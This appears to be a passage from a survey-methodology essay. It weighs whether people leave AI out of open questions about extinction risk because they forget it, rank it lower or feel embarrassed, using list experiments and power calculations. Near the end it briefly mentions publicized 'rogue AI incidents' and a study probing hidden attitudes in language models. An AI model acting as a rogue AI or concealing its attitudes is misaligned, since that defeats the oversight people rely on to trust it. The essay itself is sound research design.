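where p₁ and p₂ are the shares expected to name AI in the two groups. The 7.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 9% and 17% takes about 275 people per group. At the £0.30 that participants in the British open survey earned, 550 people would cost £165, plus the platform's fees and the work of coding the answers.

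This experiment would measure the gap but not explain it, because a list of options affects several steps of answering at once. To separate these effects, the pollster needs more groups, each given the open question with one change.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the expected effect of five changes on the share of people who name AI. Each column covers the case where one explanation accounts for the whole gap.

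| Change to the open question | The risk does not come to mind | People rank it below other causes | People withhold it | The closed question overstates concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six answer spaces instead of three | Small rise, because people search for longer | Large rise, because AI gets in at fourth or fifth place | Little change | Little change |
| A cue, "including technologies" | Large rise | Little change | Small rise, if the cue makes AI seem acceptable | Small rise, because some people take the hint |
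| Stronger anonymity | No change | No change | Rise | No change |
| A line saying that unusual answers are welcome | Little change | Little change | Large rise | Little change |
| A pick list shown afterwards | Many who left AI out pick it | Few who left AI out pick it | Many who left AI out pick it | Many who left AI out pick it, without having held the view before |

Extra answer spaces increase mentions of every cause, so the pollster has to compare the increase for AI with the increase for other uncommon answers. If mentions of AI triple while mentions of volcanoes and storms rise by half, AI was probably just outside many people's top three.

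The cue is short, but Yeager and colleagues found that a few words can substantially change the answers to an open question. "Including technologies" doesn't name AI, so respondents still have to think of it themselves. Some may assume the pollster wants a technology and name one. Another group could get the cue "including events in space". If that raised mentions of asteroids just as much, the result would provide little evidence about AI in particular. A cue's effect may also be modest, and detecting a rise from 9% to 12% takes about 1,630 people per group.

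A pollster could test whether people find AI embarrassing to mention by changing how anonymous their answers are. Anonymity is hard to increase because web respondents are already fairly anonymous, though the pollster could truthfully promise that software will count the answers and nobody will read them. It may be more informative to reduce anonymity by having an interviewer ask half of the sample the question. If people find AI embarrassing to mention, fewer should name it to an interviewer than on the web form. The interviewers would have to avoid asking "Anything else?", since that would also help people remember AI.

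The line welcoming unusual answers should make embarrassed people more likely to mention AI, but it should also do this for Joan if she leaves AI out because she thinks the pollster only wants "real" disasters. Greater anonymity would not remove that doubt. If the line raises mentions of AI and anonymity doesn't, people are probably unsure what the pollster wants rather than ashamed of their answer. The line might also encourage jokes, in which case mentions of aliens and zombies should rise too.

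Showing the pick list after the open question reveals whether people who left AI out will choose it once they see it. Some will stick to their first three answers to be consistent, so the experiment still needs a group that sees only the list. To estimate how many picks come from people with no view, the pollster could add an invented danger with a scientific-sounding name. If 5% chose it, some of the picks for AI would also be suspect. The pollster could also have people rate the likelihood of extinction by AI during the survey and again a month later. Those who made up an opinion on the spot should be less consistent than those who already had one.

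### Asking people why they left AI out

A cheaper approach is to follow the open question by asking everyone who didn't name AI, "Did you think of AI? Why did you leave it out?" Someone who says no didn't recall it, someone who says other causes are more likely ranked it lower, and someone who says it sounded silly withheld it.

When a probe asks people why they didn't mention AI, they often reconstruct their reasons. Suppose AI never crossed Joan's mind. When she reads the probe, AI seems such an obvious answer that she assumes she must have considered it, and she replies that it isn't very likely. The pollster then records that she ranked AI below other risks, though she never compared them. A respondent who left AI out because she felt silly naming it would have to admit both the belief and the embarrassment, so she may also find it easier to say that AI is unlikely. Probes will therefore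 tend to exaggerate ranking at the expense of the other explanations.

Interviewers in Germany ran into the same problem before the 2013 federal election, when they asked people who didn't plan to vote for their main reason. About 44% of the reasons concerned the political system, but the people who gave them were no more dissatisfied with democracy than others who didn't plan to vote, so some may have been making excuses. In a separate survey after the election, non-voters who blamed the system were more dissatisfied than other non-voters. People may explain what they have just done better than what they intend to do, which is a reason to show the probe immediately after the extinction question.

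Pollsters can similarly check the explanations. Respondents who say they left out AI because other causes were likelier should rate it as less likely than the three causes they wrote down. Pollsters could also ask some respondents whether they had thought of the invented danger. Since nobody could have, the share who say yes gives an idea of how many claims to have thought of AI are mistaken.

### Asking what others would say

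Blair and colleagues suggest asking respondents what they believe other people think. After the open question, a pollster could ask how many people in 100 would name AI, and whether most people would find that answer sensible or silly. If hardly anyone expected ridicule, self-censorship could explain very little.

The pollster could also describe someone who believes that AI may end humanity but doesn't mention it in a survey, and ask respondents why. Respondents can then talk about embarrassment without admitting to their own. But they may be describing how they imagine other people rather than themselves. A respondent who forgot to mention the risk might still say that the person was afraid of looking foolish.

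An experiment could test whether embarrassment keeps people from naming AI. Showing that people who expect ridicule name it less often would not be enough, because people tend to assume that others think as they do, so those who take AI seriously will also expect more agreement. Before the open question, half of the sample reads that a Nobel laureate has warned of extinction by AI, and the other half reads that several films show machines wiping out humanity. Both texts remind people of the idea, but the warning does more to make it respectable. The warning may also persuade them, so the pollster should ask everyone afterwards how likely extinction by AI is. If people who read the warning name AI more often than those who read about the films, but don't rate extinction as more likely, the warning has probably reduced embarrassment.

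### List experiments

In a list experiment, respondents report how many statements apply to them without revealing which ones. *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments* (Blair and Imai, 2012) illustrates the method with a 1991 American survey about racial prejudice. The researchers read one group three things that sometimes make people angry, including higher gasoline taxes and large corporations polluting the environment, and asked how many upset them. A second group heard the same three things plus "a black family moving next door to you".

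A version for AI would work as follows:

1. The pollster randomly divides the respondents into a control group and a treatment group.
2. The control group sees four everyday statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and reports how many are true of them.
3. The treatment group sees the same four and a fifth: "I think AI is one of the three likeliest causes of human extinction."
4. The pollster subtracts the control group's average count from the treatment group's.

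This is the difference-in-means estimator:

τ̂ = Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀

where Ȳ₁ is the average count in the treatment group, Ȳ₀ is the average count in the control group, and τ̂ is the estimated share of people who hold the belief. Because chance decided who went into which group, the four everyday statements should add about the same amount to both averages. If the control group averages 1.80 and the treatment group 1.97, the difference is 0.17, so about 17% hold the belief. The pollster never learns who they are.

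According to Blair and Imai, this calculation assumes that people answer truthfully about the sensitive statement and that adding it doesn't change how many of the other statements they count. A pollster could break the second assumption by listing causes of extinction and asking how many belong in the respondent's top three, since adding AI would push another cause out, a problem that everyday statements avoid.

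The method also fails to protect anyone who answers "five", because that answer reveals that every statement is true for them. So the four everyday statements should include some that apply to most people and some that apply to few.

Experiments are also harder to interpret if some people are ashamed of naming AI while others are proud of it. *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* (2024) reports simulations in which the usual estimators gave biased results when an answer was embarrassing in one group and desirable in another.

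### What a list experiment would cost

List experiments need large samples because only half of the respondents see the sensitive statement and the other statements add noise. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1, two groups of 1,000 give a standard error of √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 4.5 percentage points. An estimate of 17% would then have a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 26%. That interval includes 9%, so the experiment could not reliably show that 8% of people were withholding the answer.

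For 80% power to detect 8 points, the required size is:

n = 2 × 7.84 × 1² / 0.08² = 2,450 people per group

In the list experiments that Blair and colleagues reviewed, the counts for the ordinary statements varied a little less than this, with an average variance of 0.75. They calculate that a list experiment with 2,000 people would have a standard error of 4.1 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for a direct question put to the same number of people. A list experiment would need 28,000 people to match that precision.

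The effect for AI may also be smaller than 8 points. In 196 list experiments on topics that researchers expected people to under-report, the average bias was about 4 points. Detecting a 4-point bias would take 9,800 people per group.

Pollsters can survey fewer people if they give everyone two lists with different everyday statements and include the statement about AI in one of them. According to Blair and colleagues, this roughly halves the variance, so 2,450 people in total would be enough to detect 8 points. They also describe asking the direct question first and running the list experiment only on people who don't admit to the belief, which cut the variance by 12% to 50%.

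### Why a list experiment misses forgotten beliefs

A list experiment can uncover a belief that people hide, but it can't measure how many people fail to recall one. The fifth statement names AI, so everyone in the treatment group has just read about it. Joan would count the statement as true if she believed it, whether or not she would have thought of AI unprompted. Blair and colleagues make a similar point about voting, where the method may make it easier for people to admit that they didn't vote but isn't designed to correct their memories.

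Pollsters should compare the list experiment's result with answers to a direct yes-or-no question that uses the same statement about AI. Comparing it with answers to the open question wouldn't separate forgetting from hiding. Blair and Imai describe asking the control group the direct question after it has finished its list, since the treatment group has already seen the sensitive statement.

Even that comparison could miss the kind of self-censorship that Rethink Priorities suggested. If people stop feeling silly as soon as the pollster names AI, they will answer candidly in both the list experiment and the direct question, and the two figures will match. To detect this self-censorship, the pollster could ask the open question first and then run a list experiment with a different fifth statement: "I thought of AI just now but left it out because it might look silly." The list format hides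 which respondents agree with the statement, but they still have to remember correctly what they were thinking a minute earlier.

### Whether the rise since 2022 settles the matter

In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the share of American participants who name AI as an extinction risk has grown almost fivefold since 2022, to 34%. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* tentatively attributes the latest increase to faster progress in AI and a summer of heavily publicized rogue AI incidents.

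Wider coverage makes the idea easier to recall. It also makes people less afraid of looking silly if they mention it, because they may have heard scientists discuss extinction by AI on the evening news. Either effect would increase unprompted mentions, so we can't tell from this rise whether people had been forgetting the risk or withholding it.

Recall and respectability probably don't explain the whole rise. The share of Britons who chose AI from YouGov's list as one of the likeliest causes of human extinction rose from 7% in early 2022 to 17% in 2023. The list reminded people of AI and made it an acceptable answer both times, so some people had probably changed their minds about the danger.

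American surveys show a similar pattern. In 2025, 12–16% of people picked AI from YouGov's list, which would have been about 18–24% if they had made three picks each instead of about two. The Observatory's figure in 2026 was well above that, at 34%. Either AI has moved up many people's rankings since 2025, or the Observatory's participants differ from YouGov's, or some of the Observatory's participants are copying answers from chatbots.

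Pollsters could separate the explanations by repeating the experiments in every wave and tracking how the results change. If people are coming to recall AI more easily, the cue "including technologies" should make less difference each year. If AI is becoming a more respectable answer, the line welcoming unusual answers should make less difference. If more people are coming to see AI as a danger, the shares naming it on the open question and the pick list should rise together.

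Some events may also make AI easier to recall without making it more respectable. A hit film about killer robots would remind millions of people of the idea and might make it seem even more like science fiction. If mentions of AI jumped after the film's release, failure to recall would better explain why fewer people mentioned it before. A pollster would need to ask the open question shortly before the film came out.

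The Observatory's existing answers may also help separate the explanations, because it asks people to list three causes in order of probability and offers its data to anyone interested. If many people used to rank AI fourth and have been moving it up, many of the new mentions should be in third place. If people used to withhold AI wherever they ranked it, the new mentions should be spread over the three places much as the old ones were. The forgetting explanation makes no clear prediction, since people could forget a cause they would have put first.

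### Experiments already run

A limited search up to October 2026 found no list experiment on AI extinction risk with human respondents, and no randomized comparison of open and closed questions about it. It also found no survey that used follow-up probes, varied anonymity or asked about other people's answers to find out why respondents leave AI out. These last three designs are easier to miss, because a pollster may include them in a larger survey without mentioning them in the title.

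Two recent studies use similar methods for other purposes. *Hidden Topics* (2026) explores whether list experiments can uncover hidden attitudes in language models, so it doesn't measure what people believe. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) combines closed questions, including some about losing control of AI, with an open writing task. The task tests whether people describe AI in more human terms after reading certain texts, not whether they mention extinction.
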